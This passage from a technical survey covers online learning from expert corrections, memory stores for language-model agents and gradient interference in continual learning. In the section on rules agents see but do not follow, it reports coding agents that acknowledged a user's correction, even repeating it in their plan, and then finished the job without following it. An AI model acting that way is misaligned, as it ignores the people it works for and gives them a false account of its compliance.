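The halving algorithm fails if no candidate rule is right, because it eventually deletes them all. A single wrong answer from the expert can also make it delete the right rule. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) reduces a rule's influence instead of deleting it. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with more total weight. After each mistake, the learner multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by a fixed factor, such as one half.

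Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, proves the limit for a factor of one half. When the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after $M$ mistakes the $n$ rules together weigh at most $n(3/4)^M$. A rule that has erred $m$ times still weighs at least $(1/2)^m$, and it can't weigh more than all the rules together:

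$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m \leq n\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \leq \frac{m + \log_2 n}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n).$$

If the best of the 1,024 rules errs 5 times, the learner makes at most $2.41 \times (5 + 10)$, or about 36 mistakes. If one rule on the list is perfect, the limit is 24, compared with 10 for a learner that trusts every correction completely. Because $m$ counts disagreements between the best rule and the expert's answers, the formula covers both a fallible expert and an incomplete list, though the learner can't tell which it is facing.

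The limit rises with each mistake the best rule makes. If that rule is wrong on 3 per cent of 10,000 inputs, or 300, the limit is about 747. Charikar also analyses a version that picks a rule at random, in proportion to its weight. With a factor of three quarters, this version makes at most about 373 mistakes on average. Both limits are above the best rule's 300 mistakes, and a guarantee below 300 would require a list with a better rule.

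The right rule may also change, for instance when a hospital replaces its records software. Suppose the learner halves the weight of every wrong rule on every input, and the new right rule has been wrong 200 times in the past. Its weight has fallen from 1 to $2^{-200}$, and the old rule may have to fail about 200 times before the new one can outvote it. Littlestone and Warmuth solved this by having the learner stop reducing a rule's weight once it falls below a minimum. With halving and a minimum of 1/32 of the average weight, the learner makes at most 41 mistakes by their formula in each period in which one of the 1,024 rules is right throughout, however long the previous period lasted.

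### When the expert only improves the answer

Experts often improve a draft without writing the best possible version. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) modelled this kind of feedback in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. The system presents an answer, such as a translation or a ranked list of search results, and the user returns a somewhat better one. The system never receives a score or the best answer.

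The model assumes that an answer's value to the user is a weighted sum of its features, $U(x,y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where the system has access to the features $\phi$ but not the user's weights $w_*$. The system presents the answer that scores highest under its own weights. After a correction, it adds the features of the improved answer to those weights and subtracts the features of the answer it presented.

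Regret is the difference in value between the best answer and the one the system gave. If each correction closes at least a share $\alpha$ of that gap, the average regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible length of a feature vector. In plain words, the system's answers get closer to the best ones on average, but ever more slowly, and halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many rounds. If the expert closes only a tenth of the gap each time, the guarantee is ten times weaker than with perfect corrections. Corrections that fall short of $\alpha$ add a further term, which doesn't shrink if the shortfalls continue.

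In the proof, each correction increases the inner product of the system's weights and the user's weights by the improvement in value. The system already rated its own answer at least as highly as the user's, so a correction never lengthens the weight vector in the direction it already points. This limits the vector's length to at most $2R\sqrt{T}$, and the improvements therefore add up to at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$. The total regret is at most $1/\alpha$ times this bound, and dividing by $T$ bounds the average regret.

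Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can beat the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. Their worst case consists of $T$ inputs that share no features, so correcting one doesn't help with any other. Here too, whether a correction carries over to other inputs depends on what the system assumes in advance, in this case which features the inputs share.

The evidence that people give such feedback comes from sixteen students searching Google. Rankings inferred from their clicks were better than the original on about 60 per cent of queries and worse on about 10 per cent. The tests of the algorithm used simulated users, based on existing relevance labels and film ratings. Corrections that closed a tenth of the gap to the best result led to much less than ten times the regret of perfect corrections. When the simulated users' preferences didn't fit a weighted sum, average regret in the search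 test levelled off above zero.

### Why one correction fits several rules

All these algorithms learn by discarding or downgrading rules that contradict the expert. A correction therefore can't help to choose between rules that agree on the corrected case. In the hospital example, at least four rules fit one corrected date:

| Where the rule puts the day first | The corrected record | Another record from that hospital | A British record from elsewhere | An American record |
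|---|---|---|---|---|
| This record only | Day | Month | Month | Month |
| This hospital | Day | Day | Month | Month |
| All British records | Day | Day | Day | Month |
| Everywhere | Day | Day | Day | Day |

Twenty more corrections from the same hospital would rule out just one candidate rule, "this record only", but two well-chosen records are enough to identify the correct one. The expert first labels a British record from another hospital, which leaves two possible rules whatever the answer. The second record is one that those two rules would label differently, so the expert's label shows which rule is correct.

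If the right class is "all British records", the second record has to be American. The original model already reads American dates correctly, so an expert who only corrects errors would never send an American record. Corrections would reveal that the learner had applied the change too broadly only after it had started to misread American dates.

Contrasting examples can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) considers rules that are true of exactly one of $n$ inputs. A learner that asks about one input at a time may need $n - 1$ questions to find the rule, but a single contrasting example reveals it. Such savings are exceptional under the distance measure used for this result, and contrasting examples usually add little to ordinary questions.

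An expert can also give a reason for a correction. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, study a learner that justifies each answer with an earlier case. If the learner calls a horse a zebra because it resembles a previous zebra, the expert replies that the animal is a horse and, unlike the zebra, has no stripes. The researchers construct a problem in which the learner needs only one mistake if it gets such reasons but can make unlimited mistakes if it gets only labels. In a more ordinary case, where five groups of inputs are each defined by up to three features, a learner that gets reasons makes at most 15 mistakes, however many irrelevant features the inputs have.

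Relying on an expert's reasons is riskier when the expert makes mistakes. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) shows that learning is still possible if a single feature distinguishes each pair of groups. For the same model, *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) limits the learner's mistakes to $m(m-1) + mk$ for $m$ groups and $k$ faulty answers. With five groups, that is 20 mistakes plus 5 for each faulty answer. Without such a structure, Bar Oz and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always bring the learner's error rate down to the expert's.

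Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, compare how quickly different kinds of feedback lead to a solution to a single problem. The table applies their formulas, without constant factors, to a five-step solution with ten options at each step.

| Feedback | Formula for $L$ steps with $S$ options each | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
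| Whether the whole solution is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Where the first error is | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first error | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

Giving the learner the full solution is fastest here because there is only one problem to solve. The comparison doesn't measure how well learning carries over to other problems, and a full solution without a reason may not show where else it applies. Xu and colleagues also assume that the truth is among the learner's candidates and that the learner can check each candidate against the feedback. They leave open whether current language models can do this.

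A preference for simple rules narrows the choice without any help from the expert. In Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm, the learner can express this preference by giving rules unequal starting weights. Suppose one of the 1,024 rules starts with half of the total weight and the learner deletes wrong rules. The learner then makes at most one mistake if that rule is right, and still at most 10 if another rule is. The same idea works for an endless list of rules ordered from simple to complicated. With suitable starting weights, the learner makes at most 4 mistakes if the third rule is right and 40 if the millionth is. But "day first everywhere" is simpler than "day first in British records", so a preference for simplicity alone would favour the harmful rule.

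### Large neural networks

These guarantees don't extend to large language models in any useful form. Suppose every possible setting of a network's weights is a candidate rule. The small adapter described earlier has 65,536 numbers of 16 bits each, which allow $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ settings. The halving algorithm would then make at most about a million mistakes, provided that one setting was right and a computer could calculate the predictions of them all.

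*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) derives limits on the number of mistakes made in learning networks whose units output only plus or minus. Even a network with one input and one output can force unlimited mistakes unless every input stays a minimum distance, or margin, from the point where the answer flips. If only the first layer has a margin, some networks force a number of mistakes that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If every unit in every layer has a margin of at least $\gamma$, the limit grows roughly as $1/\gamma^{4L+2}$ for a network of depth $L$, which is about ten billion for a depth of two and a margin of 0.1. These limits apply to algorithms built for the proofs, not to the usual way of training language models.

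A pretrained model may still learn from a handful of corrections, because its earlier training makes some rules far more likely than others. But nobody can write down those likelihoods as starting weights for the rules and calculate a limit on the number of corrections. The theory is easier to apply to systems that keep explicit rules outside the model, such as FD-SCoPE's short programs, because engineers can test each candidate rule against past corrections and discard those that fail.

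## Storing corrections outside the model as memories and rules

An external memory can store a correction as an example or as a rule. An example records one case with its right answer, such as "on this record, 03/04/2026 means 3 April", and the model has to work out where else the correction applies. A rule, such as "in British records, the day comes first", states the range of cases it covers. If the system leaves out "in British records" when it writes the rule down, the model will start to misread American dates.

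### From a correction to a stored rule

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built a memory for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs for a user. It handles a correction in six steps:

1. **Detect it.** A model reads the user's latest message and decides whether it might contain a correction. When in doubt it assumes so, because later steps can still discard a false alarm.
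2. **Decide whether it should persist.** "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires with the task. The same request for the whole project becomes a lasting rule.
3. **Write it down.** The rule records the behaviour, its scope, and any conditions and exceptions, with exact quotations from the user as support.
4. **Reconcile it with earlier rules.** The system reuses, revises or replaces an existing rule, or adds a new one.
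5. **Retrieve it.** At the start of each later turn, a model selects the rules that apply to the task.
6. **Apply it.** The agent receives those rules as text. Where possible, a checker also inspects its actions, files and replies, and can demand a revision before the user sees the result.

Zhou and colleagues tested most of these steps separately. The table lists their results alongside the ways each step could spoil the hospital's date correction.

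| Step | How it could fail at the hospital | Result in TellOnce's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to keep it | The system treats the correction as a remark about one record | Kept 113 of 120 lasting instructions, and none of 72 that were temporary or too vague |
| Write it down | "In British records" disappears | 105 of 120 lasting instructions kept their meaning |
| Reconcile it | The system revises the rule for appointment times instead | Made the right change to the right rule in 13 of 16 cases |
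| Retrieve it | The rule stays in the store while the model reads a British record | Found 93.3% of the applicable rules in a store of 47, and 80.0% in a store of 497 |
| Apply it | The model has the rule in view and still puts the month first | Agents ignored 45% of preferences with every rule in view |

Errors in writing and retrieval compound. If they are independent, about 82 per cent of lasting instructions would reach the agent intact from the small store and 70 per cent from the large one, and the agent might still fail to follow them. The estimate is rough because the tests are small and use different cases. Accuracy also depends on the model that sorts the instructions. Two of the three models that Zhou and colleagues compared recognised all 24 instructions that were too vague to store, but Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised only 18.

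### Storing corrected examples

PatchRAG, the method that Bang and colleagues proposed, skips most of these steps. It stores each correction as an example with three parts: the original question $q_i$, the corrected answer $a_i$ and a supporting passage $c_i$. When a new question $q$ arrives, it gives every stored correction the score

$$S_i(q) = \lambda \cdot \text{sim}(q, q_i) + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{sim}(q, c_i)$$

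and copies the highest-scoring ones into the context window. To calculate the similarity, a model first turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The first term favours corrections to similar questions, and the second favours corrections with relevant evidence. Suppose one stored correction scores 0.9 for its question and 0.3 for its evidence, while another scores 0.4 and 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that Bang and colleagues used, the first correction ranks higher, by 0.60 to 0.55. With $\lambda = 0$, which amounts to an ordinary document search, the second ranks higher. With an ordinary document search, the expert's feedback barely improved results on HotpotQA, one of the three sets of questions in the experiment. Searching by keywords instead of embeddings also cut the average gain across the three sets from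 9.7 points to 1.3.

The average score rose from 52.6 to 62.3 with PatchRAG and from 52.5 to 57.3 with RAFT, which fine-tunes the same language model on the feedback. The "expert" answers came from the datasets. The test questions were paraphrases, so the store often already contained the answer. This is good evidence that retrieval reuses known answers better than fine-tuning does, but not that either method helps with new questions covered by the same rule.

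Bang and colleagues also tested the system with worse feedback. In every row after the first, the system had to find the supporting passage itself. The scores are averages over the three sets of questions.

| Expert feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| None yet | 52.6 |
| All answers right | 61.1 |
| A quarter of the answers wrong | 59.9 |
| Half of the answers wrong | 54.9 |
| Three quarters of the answers wrong | 48.2 |
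| A right and a wrong answer stored for the same question | 54.8 |
| Answer implied in a long explanation | 50.7 |
| Answer missing | 49.2 |

The system still performed fairly well when the feedback contained contradictions or a few wrong answers. Vague feedback did more harm than feedback in which half the answers were wrong, and left the system performing slightly worse than before. A stored correction without a clear answer still takes up space in the context window, so an expert who has time for only a few corrections should state the right answer in each.

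### Rules that agents see but do not follow

In everyday use, a retrieved correction often has no effect. Zhou and colleagues measured this using about two months of a real user's work with coding agents. They found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They held out 19 of these as new tasks and built the stores from the rest. The new tasks had 29 checks in total, such as whether the agent deleted its temporary files. They averaged the results over six models.

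| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, compiled into checks | 70.1% |

The agents ignored 45 per cent of the preferences even with all the rules in view, so failed retrieval was not the cause. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, so they were probably not the main cause either. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a correction, or even repeated it in their plan, and then finished the job without following it. Others recognised the preference but put the immediate task first.

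A rule in the context window makes some outputs more likely, but everything else there also affects the output, including the task and a long record of earlier steps. The model may finish without checking its work against the rule. A separate check makes that comparison and sends the work back if the work breaks the rule.

The result for Mem0 is harder to interpret because people wrote the 29 rules by hand, while Mem0 generated its own memories. The gap between them therefore reflects wording as well as retrieval. In one example, the user complained that the agent had left debug files behind again and told it to clean them up before stopping. The stored memory accurately recorded a preference for cleaning up debug files, but it didn't specify what to inspect or what would count as a violation.

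Many rules cannot be checked reliably from what the system can observe. In a separate test, this was true of 19 of 31 rules, and TellOnce correctly left all 19 as plain text. It produced a fully working check for 8 of the other 12. Before using a check, TellOnce tries it on up to nine invented cases and rejects it if any result differs from the expected one.

To test whether corrections carry over to new tasks, Zhou and colleagues ran a larger experiment with simulated users. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, played three users with hidden lists of preferences and corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, where the agent answers questions and does jobs in a workspace whose files keep changing, and from the part of MemoryArena where it plans trips. The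 figures give the share of test questions on which the agent violated at least one preference.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem, the best rival | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
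| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

The corrections clearly carried over to new tasks, but many violations remained, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which still violated a preference on more than two thirds of the ClawArena questions. The agents' task scores barely changed.

A further comparison separates the effect of the rules' text from that of the checks. When the agents received the relevant rules only as text, their violation rates on ClawArena were 49.8 per cent for Luna, 55.5 for Sol and 84.7 for Haiku. Checking and revision lowered each model's rate by another 15 or 16 points. On MemoryArena, the text alone brought violation rates down to between 14 and 17 per cent, and the checks lowered them by at most 2.7 points more.

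These results may overstate TellOnce's performance, because GPT-6 Luna both ran its checks and scored the outcome. The scorer had no information about which method had produced an answer. But if Luna misreads a preference, it may make the same mistake in both roles, and agents would then score well by satisfying a mistaken check. Zhou and colleagues also compared the simulated users with the logs of five real researchers. The simulation was good at judging when a person would object, but it identified the same underlying preference in only 67 per cent of the real corrections.

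Most of these corrections concern how a user likes the work done. Li and colleagues would call them Specs, which choose between valid answers. Zhou and colleagues also tested feedback meant to improve the work itself, which is closer to an expert's correction. A simulated user pointed out problems and supplied missing information in 60 programming tasks, and the agents then attempted 49 new ones. On the first attempt, before any feedback on the new task, Luna's quality score was 38.2 with the stored rules and 36.4 without them, and Sol's was 38.6 with them and 37.0 without. The stored rules improved how well the agents followed a user's preferences much more than they improved the quality of their code.

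### Whether the gains accumulate

In *SynAct*, Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 play an expert who revised a stored rule ten times. The agents were four smaller models, which wrote database queries, crafted items in a text game, wrote shell commands and served retail customers.

In each round, the agent attempts every training task eight times. The system then looks for situations in which different actions led to different results. It ranks these decisions by the mutual information between the action $A$ and the final outcome $O$,

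$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose four attempts gather the ingredients first and end one way, while the other four start crafting at once and end another way. The action then fully predicts the outcome, and the decision scores 1 bit. If all eight attempts end the same way, it scores 0.

The expert receives the highest-scoring decisions in one batch, writes a rule of two to four points, and describes the mistake the rule should prevent. One rule for the text game is to check for all the ingredients before starting to craft. In the next round, the agent repeats the training tasks with the rule in place, and the expert revises the rule based on the remaining failures.

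Averaged over the 16 combinations of agent and task, accuracy on held-out tasks was 28.9 per cent without a rule, 37.2 per cent after one round and 37.4 per cent after ten. It stayed between 36.7 and 38.0 per cent in the intervening rounds, so nearly all of the average gain came from the first round. Liu and colleagues report a larger gain of 11.7 points, but they chose the best of the ten rounds for each combination by its test score, which favours rounds that scored well by chance.

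The average is flat, but individual models changed in different ways. Qwen3-32B's score in the text game rose from 46.6 per cent to 58.0 after one round and 67.2 after ten. Gemma-3-12B's score on shell commands rose from 23.5 per cent to 35.8, then fell to 25.0. The later change in each case amounts to only four or five tasks, so chance may explain much of it.

SynAct's rule also has little room to accumulate lessons, because each revision has to fit into a few lines. In a related test on six combinations, a rule based on the top quarter of the decisions raised accuracy by 9.2 points, while one based on the top half raised it by 6.8. Liu and colleagues think the more varied evidence made the rule less focused. Choosing the decisions carefully may not matter much. In the final version of the experiment, random choices gave about the same gain after one round as choices based on mutual information.

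The way Liu and colleagues applied the rule understates the risk of using it in practice. The agent first attempts each test task without the rule and tries again with it only if the benchmark marks the answer wrong, so the rule can't affect tasks the agent has already solved. A hospital couldn't do this because it has no answer key for new records. When Liu and colleagues applied the rule every time, it turned between 32 and 36 right answers to the database tasks into wrong ones.

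Part of the gain may come from simply trying again. The agents' scores without the rule varied by 3.4 to 8.5 points between rounds, even though Liu and colleagues set the agent to choose its most likely output each time, which should make a retry without the rule repeat the same failure. Some failures would therefore probably have disappeared without the rule. Cupiał and colleagues' control, a retry without feedback, would have measured this effect.

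Another kind of store keeps old corrections as it adds new ones. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, used one to teach models to solve planning puzzles. The model writes out its plan step by step, including its list of possible moves from each position. A program finds the first illegal move and adds the correct list for that position to the prompt as an example. It ignores everything after that move because later errors may only result from the first. The program gives the model no further help during testing.

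The table shows DeepSeek V3's results on 100 held-out problems of each kind. A valid plan contains no illegal moves, and a successful one also reaches the goal.

| Puzzle | Valid plans before | After 60 training problems | Successful plans before | After 60 training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms on an 8×8 grid | 40% | 89% | 33% | 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 20% | 40% | 16% | 21% |
| Sokoban map without boxes | 21% | 63% | 17% | 49% |
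| Sokoban with one box to push | 19% | 46% | 13% | 20% |
| Stacking five blocks | 50% | 68% | 48% | 66% |

Kumar and Cohen report that the gains level off after 30 to 60 training problems. The maze was probably an exception, because with a map in the prompt the success rate was 21 per cent after both 30 and 60 problems but peaked at 39 per cent. The models also learned from the corrections to avoid illegal moves more reliably than they learned to plan. With one box to push, fewer than half of the valid plans reached the goal. An example of a legal move doesn't show that the move will leave the box stuck in a corner three steps later.

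In the puzzles, too, putting information in the prompt was not enough. When DeepSeek V3 got only a map and written instructions for the two rooms, 84 per cent of its plans broke the rules, for instance by going through walls. Adding complete solutions to similar problems hardly helped. With 20,000 characters of these solutions, the model solved 9 per cent of the problems, compared with 89 per cent with about 2,000 characters of corrections. Part of that difference comes from the step-by-step format, since the model solved 33 per cent using that format without any corrections.

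The gain may overstate how well the corrections apply to new situations. Each example for the grid puzzles lists the legal moves from one cell. If a training problem and a test problem have walls in the same places, that example directly answers part of the test. Stacking blocks involves no map to memorise, so the rise from 48 to 66 per cent on that task is better evidence that the corrections generalise.

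The experiment also gives reason for caution about using a model in place of the expert. Kumar and Cohen gave Claude Haiku 4.5 corrections for the maze, and 57 per cent of its plans were valid when all the corrections were right, 51 per cent when a tenth of them were wrong and 36 per cent when half were. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the corrections, 35 per cent of Haiku's plans were valid.

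### What goes wrong as the store grows

A larger store makes it harder to find the right rules. As TellOnce's store grew from 47 to 497 rules, the system missed more of the rules that applied, and the share of selected rules that were relevant fell from 84.8 to 70.2 per cent. The test used only 16 tasks, but both measures worsened steadily.

When TellOnce changed the wrong rule, it was mostly because several existing rules were closely related. Adding hundreds of other rules had little effect on how well it chose which rule to change. A hospital with separate rules for admission dates, discharge dates and dates of birth may therefore have more trouble updating them than one with a much larger store of unrelated rules.

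Retrieving irrelevant advice can make a model much less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, a memory that retrieves lessons from past tasks and always adds them to the prompt. On database queries, it reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, the weakest model on these tasks, from 47.6 to 30.0 per cent. Similarly, FD-SCoPE's anti-VEGF answers collapsed when the system reused a learned program outside its proper scope.

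When a lesson is applied can matter about as much as its content. Two competing methods normally add their stored lessons to every task. Liu and colleagues instead used those lessons only after a failure that seemed to match. Used this way, the two sets of lessons gained 4.6 and 5.0 points on the 12 combinations tested, compared with 8.2 for SynAct's own rules.

A system can lose conditions when it condenses its notes. Claude Code undid Patel's optimisations because a summary kept the change but not the reason for it. TellOnce guards against this by attaching each exception to its rule and keeping the user's own words. Even so, 15 of the 120 lasting instructions in the test did not reach the store with their meaning intact. SynAct is more prone to such losses because the expert rewrites the whole rule in every round and may drop a point that was still useful.

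Rules can also remain in force after they stop being useful. TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it, which prevents accidental deletions but keeps rules the user has forgotten. If the hospital changes its software and nobody withdraws the date rule, the model will keep following it unless a newer instruction overrides it. Deleting rules by age doesn't solve this, because Grassi's store lost nearly all the old customer intents when it kept only the latest hundred examples.

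There is little evidence about how well a store works after long use in practice. TellOnce's largest store had many rules, but they had not built up over years of changing instructions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested revisions mainly on isolated cases, not on users who repeatedly change their minds. Bang and colleagues leave open how a system should reconcile conflicting corrections as they accumulate.

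### Inspecting, withdrawing and moving stored rules

Despite these problems, a store is useful because experts can read and edit its rules. An expert who reads "put the day first" can notice that "in British records" is missing and add it. Reading the rules can also reveal the expert's own errors. When Liu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Sonnet's rules for shell commands recommended the mistake that the evidence warned against. Someone who writes such commands every day might have spotted this at a glance. But reading a sound rule won't show where the system will misapply it, as happened with FD-SCoPE.

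Deleting a stored rule is equally simple, since the model no longer receives it and the model's weights are as they were before the correction. The expert can also switch a rule off for a day and compare the results, which makes it easier to trace a new error to the rule that caused it.

Stored text can move to another model. Kumar and Cohen collected corrections from DeepSeek V3's mistakes in a prompt, gave it unchanged to several Claude models and report strong transfer. Tablan and colleagues had similar success when Mistral Large used rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, though only on the same bank tasks. A new model may still follow some rules less well than the old one did. With TellOnce's rules and checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 violated preferences on ClawArena about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Luna, although each model had built up its own store. A hospital that changes models would therefore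 have to repeat its tests.

Every retrieved rule also takes up part of the context window, and TellOnce needs extra model calls to select rules, check the work and request revisions. Zhou and colleagues did not give the competing methods the same amount of computation, so some of TellOnce's advantage may come from the extra computation.

Storing examples can also raise privacy problems, because corrected hospital records contain information about patients. Bang and colleagues warn that such stores have to comply with data protection rules. The hospital could avoid much of this risk by storing the rule about dates without the twenty records that prompted it, but it would then need another way to keep test cases for the rule.

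## How one weight update helps or damages another

A correction trained into the weights is harder to isolate than a stored rule because the model also uses those weights to read American dates and ward names. For small weight changes, engineers can predict whether training on one record will help or harm the reading of another by calculating a single number.

### The first-order rule

During training, a number called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. To learn correction A, gradient descent moves the weights $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction, from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_A$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The loss on any other case B then changes by approximately

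$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B).$$

The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Learning A also improves B if the dot product is positive, and makes B worse if it is negative. The dot product of $g_A$ with itself can't be negative, which is why a small enough step improves the case it trains on.

Suppose a model has only two weights and $\eta = 0.01$. A is a corrected British record with $g_A = (2, 1)$, B is an American record with $g_B = (1, -3)$, and C is an unseen British record with $g_C = (1, 2)$. A gradient step on A changes the loss on A by $-0.01 \times (4 + 1) = -0.05$, on B by $-0.01 \times (2 - 3) = +0.01$, and on C by $-0.01 \times (2 + 2) = -0.04$. The correction therefore also improves the model on the unseen British record and makes it slightly worse on the American one.

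If A and B used separate weights, every product would be zero and the American record would be safe. But if A shared no weights with C either, C would gain nothing. To first order, an update isolated from everything else can't improve the rest of its class, so it can only be a patch. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer as a positive dot product and interference as a negative one, and points out that sharing weights creates the potential for both. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) had already used the sign of the dot product to detect updates that would damage old tasks.

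### Forgetting and backward transfer

To measure the damage after a whole series of updates, let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Forgetting on task $i$ is the drop from $R_{i,i}$, its accuracy just after the model learned it, to $R_{T,i}$, its accuracy after the last of $T$ tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato average the same differences with the opposite sign and call the result backward transfer:

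$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

In a realistic example, Ding, Xiong and Yang (*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 4 billion weights on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Automatic rewards took the place of an expert. The table gives test scores after each stage.

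| Latest training stage | Programming | Mathematics | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 43.2 | 60.6 | 82.4 |
| Programming | 52.7 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 82.4 |
| Mathematics | 50.7 | 66.5 | 60.5 | 81.4 |
| Questions | 51.0 | 59.9 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| Writing | 50.5 | 57.7 | 62.3 | 86.5 |

By the end, programming had lost 2.2 points since its own stage, mathematics had lost 8.8 and question answering had lost nothing, so the average backward transfer was −3.7 points. Mathematics accounts for most of that loss, just as one badly damaged ability accounts for most of FD-SCoPE's average. Mathematics had also benefited most from sharing weights. Training on programming alone had raised its score by 16 points.

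Backward transfer can also be positive. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Every network saw each example once.

| Training method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One network, task after task | 53% | −8 points |
| A separate, smaller network for each task | 56% | 0 |
| One network with EWC's penalty on changing important weights | 55% | −19 points |
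| One network with GEM, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method | 86% | +5 points |
| One network, all tasks shuffled together | 83% | Not applicable |

Separate networks forgot nothing, but learning a later angle couldn't improve accuracy on an earlier one. Each had only a twentieth as many hidden units, which probably accounts for part of their low accuracy. With five passes over each task instead of one, accuracy fell to 43 per cent for the network trained on one task after another and rose to 89 per cent for the one trained on shuffled data. Repeating the new material made forgetting worse when the old material was absent.

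### How often updates conflict

The most direct measurements of single updates come from robotics. In *MorphAct*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used recorded demonstrations of 65 kitchen tasks, such as closing a drawer or turning on a tap. They took one gradient step on sixteen samples from one task, measured the loss on other samples, and restored the original weights before trying the next task. They did this four times per task with different samples, for 260 updates in total.

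Every update reduced the loss on its own samples, by 2.4 per cent on average, but raised the loss on between 22 and 46 of the other 64 tasks. Over all pairs of tasks, the loss rose 8,310 times and fell 8,326 times, so an update was about as likely to harm another task as to help it.

On unseen demonstrations of the same task, the loss rose 133 times and fell 127 times, which is the more worrying result for anyone correcting a model. Each step improved the samples it was trained on but had no better than an even chance of improving similar ones. The effects were small, though. When the loss on another task rose, it rose by 0.04 per cent on average and never by more than 0.8 per cent. The researchers measured loss on demonstrations, not whether the robot succeeded, and the experiment involved no expert corrections.

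Larger batches of corrections should do better. Suppose each correction's gradient has a part common to the whole class and a part specific to that record, and the specific parts are unrelated. Averaging twenty gradients leaves the common part unchanged and makes the specific part about 4.5 times smaller, since $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. But if all twenty records come from one clerk, the effects of that clerk's habits also remain in the average.

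Even different wordings of the same task can push a model's weights in opposite directions. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared the gradients from several phrasings of the same examples. For 57 per cent of the weights in a small Llama model, at least two phrasings gave gradients of opposite sign, and averaging the gradients across phrasings cancelled about a fifth of their size.

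Three unrelated gradients would disagree in this way on 75 per cent of the weights, so the disagreement does not necessarily mean serious conflict. Overall, the phrasings mostly agreed. The average cosine similarity between their gradients (the dot product divided by the product of their lengths) was 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the lowest for any pair was 0.29. By the first-order rule, training on one phrasing should therefore help with the others.

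Sadrieh's remedy ignores, for each weight, the phrasings that disagree with the majority. In the two small models, where he trained all the weights, this roughly halved the variation in scores between phrasings. The advantage disappeared in two larger models that he trained with LoRA adapters.

### Damage that the gradients do not predict

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, training on question answering lowered the mathematics score by 6.6 points. Yet the first-order rule would have predicted almost no effect, because the two subjects' gradients over the whole model had a cosine similarity close to zero. They measured the gradients in a separate run that mixed all four subjects, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the rule also has limits.

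One is curvature. If later training moves the weights by $\delta$, the exact change in the loss on B is

$$L_B(\theta + \delta) - L_B(\theta) = g_B \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\bar{H}_B\,\delta,$$

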